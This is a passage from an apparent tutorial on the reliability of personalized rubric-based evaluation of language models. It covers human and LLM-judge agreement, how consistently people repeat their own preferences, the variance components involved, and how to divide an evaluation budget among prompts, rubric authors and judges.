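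A new group of raters might agree even less. Zhang and colleagues ran pilot studies before each of the first two stages and took agreement into account when choosing the final raters. For the question about relevance, they began with seven people, removed two whose answers were far from the others', and kept three whose pairwise kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. This is a sensible way to exclude careless raters, but it can also exclude careful people with unusual views.

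*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop in agreement when prompts became personal. The paper studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers to coding problems on behalf of two invented users, a novice who wants detailed explanations and an advanced developer who wants concise, technical answers. Some prompts came directly from coding benchmarks, and a language model had rewritten others to suit the user. The students agreed on the better answer 94.4% of the time for the original prompts but only 40.0% for the personalized ones.

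The 40% figure comes from only 24 pairwise comparisons of the students' verdicts on personalized prompts, covering at most ten pairs of answers. All six students judged one of those pairs, which accounts for 15 of the 24 comparisons. If they had split three against three on it, 6 of the 15 comparisons would have shown agreement, which is exactly 40%. A single difficult pair of answers could therefore have produced most of the drop.

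The 94.4% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary comparisons. Three language models judged the answers before the students did, and the team kept only pairs on which at least two models chose the same winner. It also left out very long answers. The personalized prompts went through the same selection, so both figures come from cases that should have been relatively easy, and the selection doesn't explain the difference between them.

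In interviews, the students said the work was exhausting and that they sometimes skimmed long answers. They also found it hard to tell whether an answer satisfied a technical preference they didn't share or fully understand. Itzhak and colleagues reasonably call the personalized results inconclusive. Personal criteria may be inherently hard for outsiders to judge, or these students may have struggled because they were tired and poorly matched to the users.

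In the same study, the students also compared the answers on seven separate qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's way of working. Even for the original prompts, they agreed on only 54.5% of these verdicts, although agreement rose to 78.9% after the team removed every verdict in which either student chose a tie. They often agreed on which answer was better overall but not on whether it was clearer or suited the user's workflow. This result may matter more for rubrics than agreement on the better answer overall, because a rubric's score is built from judgments of separate qualities.

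In these studies, low agreement between people is a problem only if they were trying to answer the same question. The experts who ranked research reports for Hwang and colleagues each judged what was useful to them, so two experts could disagree and both be right. The students judging for the same novice, however, were supposed to reach the same verdict, so low agreement between them would be a problem.

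Neither Itzhak and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues could check their raters' judgments against the users' own. The first study used invented users, and the second used real ones from a public collection of conversations that identifies people only by scrambled IP addresses.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rough comparison, because its 87 participants judged answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to stored information about the participant and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use this information where relevant, participants preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time, preferred the other answer 41.9% of the time, and considered the two about the same 19.4% of the time. Participants therefore judged the personalized answer no better in 61.3% of cases, fairly close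 to the 54.6% that Zhang and colleagues found with outside raters.

Outsiders may thus estimate the overall benefit of personalization about right. But the two studies used different questions, models and answers, so the similarity could be a coincidence. The similarity also doesn't show that an outsider would choose the same answer as the user in a particular case. If half of Nora's friends liked tables, an outsider could estimate that share correctly and still not know whether Nora wanted one.

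### When people repeat their own choice

Two people can disagree because their standards consistently differ or because each person judges inconsistently. Telling these causes apart requires each person to judge the same work more than once. In one study from Brookhart's review, three graders scored 40 student papers on a four-level scale. They chose exactly the same level as one another 37% of the time, but when they rescored a paper, they chose the same level as before 78% of the time. Much of their disagreement therefore came from stable differences in their standards.

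People can be much less consistent about borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how many of the disputes came from physicians who might have changed their minds.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how consistently people repeat their own personal preferences. Three days after making their choices, ten participants compared 75 of the same pairs of answers again, without seeing what they had chosen before. They preferred the same answer in 51 comparisons, or 68.0%. If each answer is equally likely to win, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, about the same as for two different physicians in HealthBench, although the tasks are very different.

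This result limits how well any judge can do. Suppose there are only two options, and each time someone faces a particular comparison, they make their usual choice with probability a. They will then make the same choice on two occasions with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If a is 0.8 for every comparison, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the observed rate. Even a perfect judge, one that always names the person's usual choice, would match a single recorded choice only 80% of the time.

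The limit could also be lower. Suppose people have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%. They would again repeat themselves 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the time. A perfect judge would match all the firm choices but only half of the random ones, for a total of 68%. Any other mixture that gives the observed rate produces a limit between these two values. The same calculation gives separate limits for strong and slight preferences:

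| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Best possible match with one recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 74–85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 59–71% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 68–80% |

A judge that matches 75% of people's recorded choices could therefore be almost as good as possible, and comparing it with 100% would overstate its errors. Because consistency was low, the researchers tested their own system only on pairs where participants had called one answer "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but it leaves out the close decisions, where people may need the most help.

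If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around the 68% would run from about 57% to 79%, but it should be wider because all 75 came from only ten people. The calculation with two options also ignores that participants could answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the 24 changes may have been a loss of preference rather than a reversal.

Consistency could be lower in ordinary use. The study chose pairs in which the stored information made a large difference to the answer, and people may be less consistent when two answers are more alike. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier choices after only three days. But a few changes may have been reasonable. Someone who asked for travel advice on Monday and booked the trip on Tuesday might want a different answer on Thursday.

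These limits apply to choices between whole answers, and a person's verdicts on single criteria could be more consistent. Nora would reach the same verdict on her word limit every time if she counted the words. Her verdict on whether an answer uses everyday words might change with her mood, or because she had learned what "principal" meant from an earlier answer. Her overall preference also depends on how she weighs length against clarity, which could change from day to day even if her verdicts on the individual criteria didn't.

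Asking Nora more than once would help separate her usual view from a passing one. If she makes her usual choice 80% of the time, the majority of three separate choices will match it about 90% of the time, so a judge that always picks her usual choice could agree with her recorded answer about 90% of the time instead of 80%. Repetition doesn't help when she has no real preference, because the majority of three random choices is still random. For those comparisons, it would be better to let her record a tie than to count either answer as correct.

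## How reliably language models judge personal criteria

Suppose an answer uses the word "principal", which Nora doesn't know, so for her it fails her criterion on everyday words. A language model could still mark the criterion as met both times it reads the answer, and a model from another company and three people hired to check both models could all agree.

A judge can pass any of these checks and fail the next. It can be perfectly consistent because it makes the same mistake every time, two models trained on similar text can share a mistake, and the people who check its verdicts may have different standards from Nora's. A failed check is more informative. For example, a judge that often changes its verdict on the same answer can't match Nora's verdicts closely, whatever her standards are.

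### Criteria with a known answer

Language models judge personal criteria best when they are told exactly what to look for. Ning and colleagues tested phone agents and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each agent had met each criterion. On a sample of 100 attempts, it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89). Gemini 3.7 Flash then judged all the attempts and agreed with Claude on 95.9% of criteria. The two models agreed about as often on the fictional user's choices as on the required operations.

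These judges received the user's profile and any details that only the user knew, so they didn't have to work out what the user wanted. If the user wanted a table for four at 7:30, the judge only had to check whether those details were on the screen. Nora's word limit can be checked this directly, unlike her wish for everyday words. The study also can't show how often people agree on these criteria, because only one annotator labeled each attempt.

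Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 language models as judges of much longer material. The models read reports by research agents, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,400. In each case, the judge decided whether one report or record met a single criterion. Two groups of people independently labeled all 2,458 cases and agreed on 90.4% of them. The team settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

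The results use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that are met and on criteria that aren't. A judge that marks everything as met therefore scores 50%.

| Material | Best judge | Human annotators, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 94.5% |
| Coding records | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the annotators, who had an advantage because their own verdicts helped determine the correct labels. But the team had first removed criteria that called for a subjective preference or that nobody could check from the available evidence, which might have excluded a criterion like "everyday words".

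The judges' two common mistakes were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. For example, Victor's rubric requires a table with three rates. A judge could wrongly accept a table with only two, or reject one with all three because it has no title. A model's strictness could depend on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding records and lenient about research reports.

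Three of the strongest judges mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16% for research and 21% for coding. A second model therefore has a good chance of catching a mistake that the first would repeat.

Asking one model several times and taking the majority verdict helps less. If a judge has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict each time, the majority of five verdicts is right 68% of the time. If its chance is 10% because it consistently misreads the criterion, the majority is right less than 1% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit and that more votes couldn't correct a judge's consistent errors.

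### When judges disagree

Accuracy falls sharply on criteria that the judging models disagree about. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected such criteria from tests of how well models follow instructions. Four language models first judged each answer against its whole rubric, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed formed an easy set. For the rest, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons, and the criteria on which those two agreed formed a hard set.

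Four judges were tested on both sets, with these balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

These are older models, and the figures understate how well they would do on an ordinary rubric, because even the easy set leaves out criteria that caused no dispute. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160 cases, so some verdicts counted as errors may be correct. The best score on the hard set was 84.8%, by o3, which had helped decide the labels.

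Agreement between judges is still useful evidence on criteria like these. In a preliminary test against human labels, the four original judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. An evaluator could accept unanimous verdicts and send the others to a person. That wouldn't catch the mistake about "principal", because everybody except Nora agreed on it.

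The choice of judge can change a score a lot. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same answers from a small model. When the judges read the whole rubric at once and gave no reasons, the model met 55% of the criteria according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. When they judged one criterion at a time and explained each verdict, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Judging criteria separately was also more accurate. When GPT-4.1 explained its verdicts, it was 82.2% accurate on separate criteria and 70.4% accurate on whole rubrics.

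Peng and colleagues found a similar problem with long coding records, where every judge they tested did worse with four or five criteria at a time. For research reports, the effects were small and mixed. Judging Nora's five criteria separately would cost little and avoid the risk.

### Facts, roles and tone

How well a judge agrees with people depends on what the criterion gives them to check. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied how answers change when a user asks a model to take on a role, such as a data scientist. Qwen3.5-397B judged the answers against checklists written for each task. Three people applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of answers, giving 2,443 verdicts to compare:

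| What the criteria assess | Kappa between the judge and each person |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer reflects the assigned role | 0.77–0.83 |
| Depth of expertise | 0.76–0.78 |
| Whether the result is complete and usable | 0.73–0.78 |
| Correct facts about the field | 0.69–0.80 |
| Absence of unsupported details | 0.49–0.63 |
| Consistency with commitments made earlier | 0.43–0.57 |
| Suitable tone and register | 0.36–0.54 |
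| Consistent style through the conversation | 0.06–0.51 |

Agreement was highest on whether the answer reflected the assigned role, a criterion about style. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because the role gave everyone something definite to compare the answer with. A suitable tone had no such reference, and people also agreed weakly with each other about it. A rubric for Nora could provide a reference by listing the financial terms she doesn't know, so that the judge looks for those words instead of guessing what counts as everyday language.

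Part of the gap may arise because, for the same rate of agreement, kappa is lower when judges mark nearly all criteria as met. The judge gave the tested models an average of about 89 out of 100 for tone and 71 for reflecting the role, so it must have marked a much larger share of the tone criteria as met. With 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.76 if each judge marked 70% of criteria as met, but 0.44 if each marked 90%, as in the earlier example. That difference is about as large as the gap in the table.

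Pan and colleagues found that language models were not clearly better at judging criteria about form than criteria about style. GPT-4o was right on 67.0% of form criteria and 74.7% of style criteria, while o3-mini was right on 87.3% and 78.5%. The way they selected criteria may explain this, because they removed those on which the judges readily agreed, which probably included many simple checks of form. GPT-4o did worst, at 61.3%, on whether items were in the required order, which may be obvious to a person. When a program can check a criterion exactly, as with Nora's word limit, there is no reason to use a language model.

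Even good agreement on individual verdicts doesn't guarantee that a comparison will hold under another judge. Ji and colleagues had four models judge the same 200 pairs of answers with the same checklists. These are the changes that each judge attributed to the assigned role, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and usable result | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
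| Correct facts | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency with commitments | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

Two judges found that assigning a role made the facts slightly better, and the other two found that it made them slightly worse, although Qwen's verdicts on facts had agreed well with people's. An effect of 0.08 on this scale means that the answers met only 2% more of the criteria. If two judges disagree on 10% of verdicts, a slight tendency to favor one kind of answer in doubtful cases is enough to reverse an effect of that size. These reversals are an example of the interaction that limits how reliable a single judge can be. The large improvement in usable results appeared with every judge.

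### Judging from a profile

When a user hasn't stated her criteria, a judge may have to infer them from a description of her. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) were among the first to test this against the choices of the people described, in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave a language model a person's profile and two responses and asked which one that person had preferred or written, so random guessing would be right half the time.

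GPT-4, the best judge at the time, was right in 72.5% of cases on average over four datasets. The average was raised by a score of 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts, where one of the two options plainly matched a trait in the profile. On the other three datasets, GPT-4 averaged 65%: 72.8% on choices between chatbot responses, 63.5% on answers to opinion surveys and 59.1% on reactions to sad news stories.

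Dong and colleagues blame this mainly on profiles that don't contain the relevant information. Knowing that someone is a doctor barely helps predict which drinks they like. Likewise, an accountant like Victor might plausibly want a formula, but many accountants would be happy with a short answer.

GPT-4's stated certainty partly predicted its accuracy. When it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right about 80% of the time for the surveys and 90% for the chatbot responses, but those cases made up only 16% and 12% of the data. An evaluation that kept only these judgments would discard most of people's choices and would probably favor people whose wishes are typical of their profile.

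High accuracy also doesn't show that the judge tailored its judgments to the person. Dong and colleagues repeated the test on chatbot responses with a profile containing only the person's religion. Adding up their counts for confident and unconfident cases gives an accuracy of 72.7%, the same as with the full profile. The judge was apparently choosing the response most people would prefer. For the surveys, though, the full profile raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.4%.

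People did no better at this task. On 300 survey questions, the majority answer of three outside annotators matched the real person's answer 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4's matched 62.3% of the time. On average, two annotators agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. On their most confident cases, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time and the annotators 71%, but each figure is based on fewer than 50 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. A judge that does as well as outside annotators can therefore still be a poor guide to what the person wants. People are also inconsistent about their own preferences, so even the best possible judge would be less than 100% accurate.

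### A stated preference and a general impression

Judges don't always agree, even when they are told the user's preference. In *PrefIx* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), simulated users had preferences about how an agent should work with them, such as how often it should ask for confirmation. Four language models read each conversation and gave it eight ratings from 1 to 5. One was for how well the agent's behavior matched the user's preference, which the judge could see along with an example of the right behavior. The other seven covered qualities such as efficiency and coherence.

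Each judge was very consistent with itself. Over 20 repeated runs on five conversations, scores typically varied by 0% to 2.2% of their average, depending on the judge. But the judges agreed much less with each other. The intraclass correlation for a single judge was only 0.49 to 0.58 across the eight ratings, with the rating for the user's preference at the bottom of that range. Differences in harshness can't explain all of this disagreement, because correlations between pairs of judges, which ignore those differences, were also only about 0.4 to 0.7.

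Averaging the four judges raised the intraclass correlation to between 0.80 and 0.85. The standard formula for an average of k judges is

ICCₖ = k · ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC₁)

where ICC₁ is the figure for a single judge. For the user's preference, this gives 4 × 0.492 / (1 + 3 × 0.492), or 0.795. The improvement comes from canceling out the judges' individual differences, so a bias that all four share would remain. The figure also applies to single conversations and doesn't show how reliably the judges would rank models.

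Li and colleagues then had five volunteers rate 20 of the conversations. The volunteers' average ratings correlated with the language models' scores at 0.52 to 0.78, with 0.75 for the user's preference. This is encouraging, but the volunteers were outsiders too, and there were no real users to report whether they were satisfied.

Judges in both PrefIx and the phone-agent benchmark knew what the user wanted, so much of the difference in agreement is probably due to the form of the question. The phone-agent judges checked whether the agent had booked the right restaurant at the right time. The PrefIx judges had to turn a whole conversation into one number, which left them free to weigh its parts differently. Their scores for the seven general qualities were also closely related, with an internal consistency of 0.94 out of 1. The developers consider this a strength, but it could also mean that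 each judge based all seven scores on one overall impression. If a judge did that with Nora's rubric, a pleasant answer might be marked as meeting a word limit it had exceeded. Judges can also give credit for text that only sounds personal, as in the experiment where a model pretended to know the user.

### Judges that barely respond to the rubric

A judge that relies on its overall impression causes a particular problem when the rubrics change. Suppose its score is a mixture of the correct score under the rubric, S, and a general impression of the answer, G, which is the same under every rubric:

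judged score = (1 − u)S + uG

Here u is the weight the judge gives to its impression. When evaluators score two people's answers under both people's rubrics, G cancels out of the own-minus-other difference, which becomes (1 − u)D. If u is 0.5, model X's difference of 0.40 for Priya and Tom shrinks to 0.20, and the evaluators would conclude that the model adapts less than it does.

The same fault makes rubrics look more reliable than they are. If two authors write rubrics for Nora, a judge with u = 0.5 halves the difference between the scores from their rubrics, which cuts the variance due to the rubrics to a quarter. A judge that ignored the rubric would make any two authors appear to agree perfectly.

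Scoring the same answers under two different rubrics can show whether a judge follows the rubric it is given. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had seven judges do this with proofs that five language models had written for 272 university-level mathematics problems. The course rubric requires textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, while the expert rubric allows a proof to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. A sound proof that skips such a step should lose marks only under the course rubric, so a judge that gives it the same mark under both isn't applying the difference between them.

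The human experts graded only under the expert rubric, so there is no human measure of how much scores should change when the rubric does. Compared with the experts' grades, several judges were too generous. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores from Claude Opus 4.5 were up to 0.18 too high, and those from Llama up to 0.36. A judge that already gives nearly full marks has little room to raise its scores under a milder rubric. But a judge can be too generous and still respond fully to a change of rubric, for example if it adds 0.1 to every score.

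Other results show that rubrics do influence judges. In RubricBench, for example, the same models judged far more accurately with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Evaluators can check whether a particular judge is applying a criterion by also testing it on the opposite criterion. An answer either contains a table or doesn't, so a judge that marks both "contains a table" and "contains no table" as met, or marks neither as met, is responding to something other than the criterion.

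### Agreement with which people?

A judge's agreement with people also depends on whom the evaluators ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, the collection of summaries that Anand had used to check rankings. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had these correlations with the two groups:

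| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judge would seem fairly good to evaluators who had only the expert ratings and useless to those who had only the crowdworkers' ratings. Using a larger judge doesn't remove this difference. Across six sizes of Qwen, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

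The crowdworkers' ratings were fairly consistent with one another. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the reliability of the group's average was above 0.8. But the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variance in their ratings, no more than expected by chance, while the article explained 11% to 16%. For the experts, the system explained 18% to 34%. The crowdworkers' ratings could therefore reliably distinguish one summary from another without helping to compare the systems.

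Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. Unlike the other group, the experts also rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. The difference in results comes from a single dataset, and its cause is unknown.

A judge of personal rubrics needs to be checked again when the rubrics come from a different kind of person. A judge that matches physicians' verdicts on medical criteria may still misjudge what a frightened patient would find reassuring, and high agreement among the physicians wouldn't reveal this. The most relevant test of a judge for Nora is a sample of answers she has marked herself, and a judge that passes it still needs a separate test for Victor.

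### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

An evaluator could try to make scores more reliable by removing the criteria that judges apply inconsistently. To find them, the evaluator has several judges mark the same answers and calculates two variances for each criterion. One measures how much the answers differ in the share of judges who mark the criterion as met. The other measures how much the judges disagree about the same answer, and is p(1 − p) for an answer that a share p of judges mark as meeting the criterion.

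Here are invented results for ten answers to Nora, with many judges:

| Criterion | Share of judges who say "met" | Variance between answers | Variance from disagreement | Reliability of one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the $188 | 100% for all ten | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Fewer than 150 words | 100% for five, 0% for five | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Everyday words | 90% for five, 50% for five | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

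The last column is the variance between answers divided by the sum of the two variances. A rule that keeps only reliable criteria would drop "everyday words". It might also drop the $188 criterion, because all ten answers got it right and so don't vary. That would be a mistake, since the judges agree perfectly on this criterion and it would identify the next model that gets the sum wrong. An evaluator should therefore look at how much the judges disagree as well as at the reliability.

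Dropping the disputed "everyday words" criterion would make Nora's score more repeatable, but it would also change what the score measures. Suppose an answer gives the right figure in fewer than 150 words, with one worked example and no formula or table, but is full of unexplained jargon. It scores 15/20, or 0.75, under her full rubric and 15/15 without that criterion, so an answer Nora can't understand would get full marks.

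Disputed criteria are often personal. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preference before testing their judges, and Pan and colleagues discarded cases that their final two judges couldn't settle. Both decisions make sense for collecting labels that most people would accept. But in a rubric for Nora, disagreement between outsiders may mean that only she can say what the criterion requires.

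An answer's score also depends on how the judge treats criteria that don't apply to it. Ji and colleagues let their judge mark a criterion as not applicable and left it out of the score. Suppose Nora's rubric had a separate five-point criterion, "explains every financial term", and an answer earned 12 of her other 20 points without using any financial terms. It would score 17/25 (0.68) if the judge marked the criterion as met, 12/20 (0.60) if not applicable, and 12/25 (0.48) if not met. Nora probably wanted an answer that avoids financial terms, so her rubric should count such an answer as meeting the criterion.

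Before dropping a disputed criterion, the evaluator should ask Nora whether it matters to her. If it doesn't, removing it makes the rubric more reliable and closer to what she wants. If it does, she can say which words she finds difficult, or judge that criterion herself while the language model judges the rest.

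## How many prompts, rubric authors and judges an evaluation needs

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on more prompts, more rubric authors or more judges. The best mix depends on which variance components are large and on what claim the evaluation is meant to support. The evaluator therefore starts by specifying that claim and the facets it covers, then runs a small crossed pilot to estimate the components. With those estimates, the formulas for relative and absolute error predict how precise each affordable design would be.

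### The claim and its facets

Harsh rubrics and judges don't bias a comparison between models A and B as long as both models face the same ones. But they do bias a claim that A scores at least 0.8, because they lower A's score. A claim that A is better than B for Nora also rests on a comparison, but all the prompts have to be hers. A claim that a model adapts to people requires the swap design, with pairs of people who share a prompt.

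The evaluator must also decide which facets to treat as random. A company that will always use the same judge can treat it as fixed. Rubric authors should usually be random, since a benchmark is of little use if its ranking would change with another equally qualified author.

### A small crossed pilot

Published work is rarely a good source for the components. Of the papers Anand audited that compared systems using a language-model judge, only about one in five reported whether the evaluation had been repeated.

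Suppose a pilot has 20 prompts, six models, three rubric authors and three judges. Each author writes a rubric for every prompt, making 60 rubrics, and each judge scores every answer under all three rubrics for its prompt. If each judge call scores one answer under one rubric, the pilot needs 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 calls per model. A smaller pilot that only repeated the judging would not measure the effect of the rubric, which Gerek and colleagues found to be about four times as large as the judge's inconsistency.

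To estimate σ²mj, the analyst averages each model's scores under each judge, which gives 18 averages. Subtracting each model's overall level and each judge's overall harshness leaves the judges' preferences for particular models, plus noise. The noise adds to the variance of these leftovers, so the analyst subtracts the expected noise variance. The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab derives this correction. If the residual variance is 0.030 and each average covers 60 scores, the noise variance is 0.030/60 = 0.0005. If the leftovers have a variance of 0.0014, the estimate of σ²mj is 0.0009.

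The same method estimates σ²ma, but with more noise, because each author has written only 20 rubrics. If σ²mr:p is 0.020, the noise variance is 0.020/20 + 0.030/60 = 0.0015. If σ²ma were 0.0004, the leftover variance would be 0.0019, most of it noise.

### Three ways to spend 300 judge calls

Suppose the pilot produces the invented components from earlier, with σ²mp at 0.010, σ²mr:p at 0.020 and σ²ma at 0.0004, along with a σ²mj of 0.0009 and a residual of 0.030. With one rubric per prompt, the relative error is

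σ²δ = σ²ma/nₐ + σ²mj/nⱼ + σ²mp/nₚ + σ²mr:p/nₚ + σ²e/N

where nₐ is the number of authors and N is the number of judge calls per model, here 300. The evaluator could use one author and one judge for 300 prompts. Another option is to have three judges score every answer to 100 prompts. Or the evaluator could divide 300 prompts among three authors and three judges, so that each prompt has one of each:

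| Error term | 300 prompts, one author, one judge | 100 prompts, one author, three judges | 300 prompts, three authors, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model by author | 0.0004/1 = 0.000400 | 0.0004/1 = 0.000400 | 0.0004/3 = 0.000133 |
| Model by judge | 0.0009/1 = 0.000900 | 0.0009/3 = 0.000300 | 0.0009/3 = 0.000300 |
| Model by prompt | 0.010/300 = 0.000033 | 0.010/100 = 0.000100 | 0.010/300 = 0.000033 |
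| Model by rubric | 0.020/300 = 0.000067 | 0.020/100 = 0.000200 | 0.020/300 = 0.000067 |
| Residual | 0.030/300 = 0.000100 | 0.030/300 = 0.000100 | 0.030/300 = 0.000100 |
| Total | 0.001500 | 0.001100 | 0.000633 |
| Minimum detectable difference | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

With 300 prompts, one rubric author and one judge, the smallest detectable difference is 0.107. The author's and judge's preferences account for 87% of the error, so even unlimited prompts would only lower the detectable difference to 0.100. Sharing the same 300 prompts among three authors lowers it to 0.097, sharing them among three judges lowers it to 0.083, and doing both lowers it to 0.070.

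The same judge must score all the models' answers to a given prompt, using the same rubric. Each judge should also get an equal share of each author's rubrics. If one judge applied all of one author's rubrics, nobody could tell the judge's preferences from the author's.

The three designs use the same number of judge calls, but their costs may differ. The 100-prompt design needs a third as many rubrics and answers, which saves money if experts charge for an hour's work per rubric. If three authors divided those 100 rubrics among themselves and all three judges still scored every answer, the detectable difference would fall from 0.092 to 0.080, with no extra rubrics or calls.

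Smaller differences require much larger evaluations. To detect a difference of 0.05, this evaluator would need about 300 prompts with eleven authors and eleven judges, or 600 prompts with six of each.

Extra judges aren't always worth having. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), language models used detailed rubrics to grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six. If a pilot shows that the judges barely differ in which models they favor, the money for extra judges should go to more prompts and rubric authors instead.

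A pass mark is harder to support than a ranking. Suppose differences in difficulty and harshness between prompts and their rubrics again have a variance of 0.050, and add 0.001 for the overall harshness of authors and 0.003 for that of judges. For the best of the three designs,

σ²Δ = 0.000633 + 0.050/300 + 0.001/3 + 0.003/3 = 0.00213

The margin of error for one model's score is 1.96√0.00213, or 0.09. A model whose true score is 0.80 could easily score 0.72 or 0.88. Unlimited prompts would only reduce the margin to 0.08, so using a pass mark requires either more judges and authors or a decision to treat the current ones as fixed.

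### How wrong the plan could be

A pilot with six models and three judges gives only a rough estimate of σ²mj. After the analyst subtracts the models' levels and the judges' harshness, the 18 averages contain only (6 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 10 independent pieces of information. If the preferences are roughly normal, an estimate of 0.0009 has a 95% interval of about 0.0002 to 0.0038. The detectable difference, predicted to be 0.070, could then be from 0.055 to 0.111, even if every other component were exactly right. The interval for σ²ma runs from zero to about 0.004.

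More prompts reduce the noise in each average but don't add models, authors or judges, so estimates of how much those vary can remain imprecise. In a November 2026 tutorial, Kishore estimated the variance in harshness between three simulated judges at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

The variance between models, σ²m, is even harder to estimate because the precision of the estimate depends only on the number of models. With 42 systems and nine judges, Anand could estimate the detectable difference to within about 7%, but the interval for σ²m was wider than the estimate. The detectable difference is therefore a better planning target than the generalizability coefficient, which requires an estimate of σ²m.

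A rough pilot can still identify the best design. Messing used 30 items from a 150-item study to predict the full study's error variance. The prediction was within 5.8% for choices between two answers but 25.5% too low for ratings on a scale, which would make the smallest detectable difference look about 14% smaller than it is. Both pilots ranked the sources of error correctly. This was a fairly easy test, because the pilot items came from the full study and were rated by the same three judges.

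In the 300-call example, the design with three authors and three judges is at least as good as the other two in every row of the table, so it has the smallest error whatever the true components are. The size of its advantage is uncertain because it depends on the estimated components.

### Rotating the judges

Giving each judge a share of the prompts is the idea behind CyclicJudge, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026. They write the score that one judge gives to one of a model's answers as

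X = μ + α + β + γ + ε

μ is the average score the whole panel of judges would give this model, α is the effect of the prompt, and β is the variation between the model's attempts at the same prompt. The judge's offset γ is how far that judge's scores for this model tend to be above or below the panel's average, and ε is everything else. Because the analysis treats each model separately, γ combines the judge's general harshness with any preference for or against the model. The offsets of the whole panel add up to zero by definition.

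Suppose K judges from a panel of T score m answers to each of n prompts. The variance of the model's average score is

σ²α/n + σ²β/(nm) + σ²ε/(nmK) + (σ²γ/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

The last term comes from the choice of judges and disappears only when the evaluation uses the whole panel (K = T). But having every judge score every answer leaves less money for new answers.

The proof compares three ways of spending B judge calls per prompt. The prompt term σ²α/n is the same for all three, so it drops out:

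| Strategy | Answers per prompt | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge scores every answer | B/T | (Tσ²β + σ²ε)/(nB) |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each answer | B | (σ²β + σ²γ + σ²ε)/(nB) |
| Judges take turns | B | (σ²β + σ²ε)/(nB) |

Rotating the judges uses each one equally often, so their offsets cancel, and every call grades a new answer. The variance is lower than the first strategy's by (T − 1)σ²β/(nB) and lower than the second's by σ²γ/(nB). Neither difference can be negative, so rotation never has a higher variance than either strategy.

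With one call per prompt, the judges rotate across the prompts, so five judges would each score 16 of MT-Bench's 80 questions. With 82 questions, two judges would each score one extra, but this imbalance matters less as the number of calls grows. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the prompts first, so that no judge ends up with all the questions on one topic.

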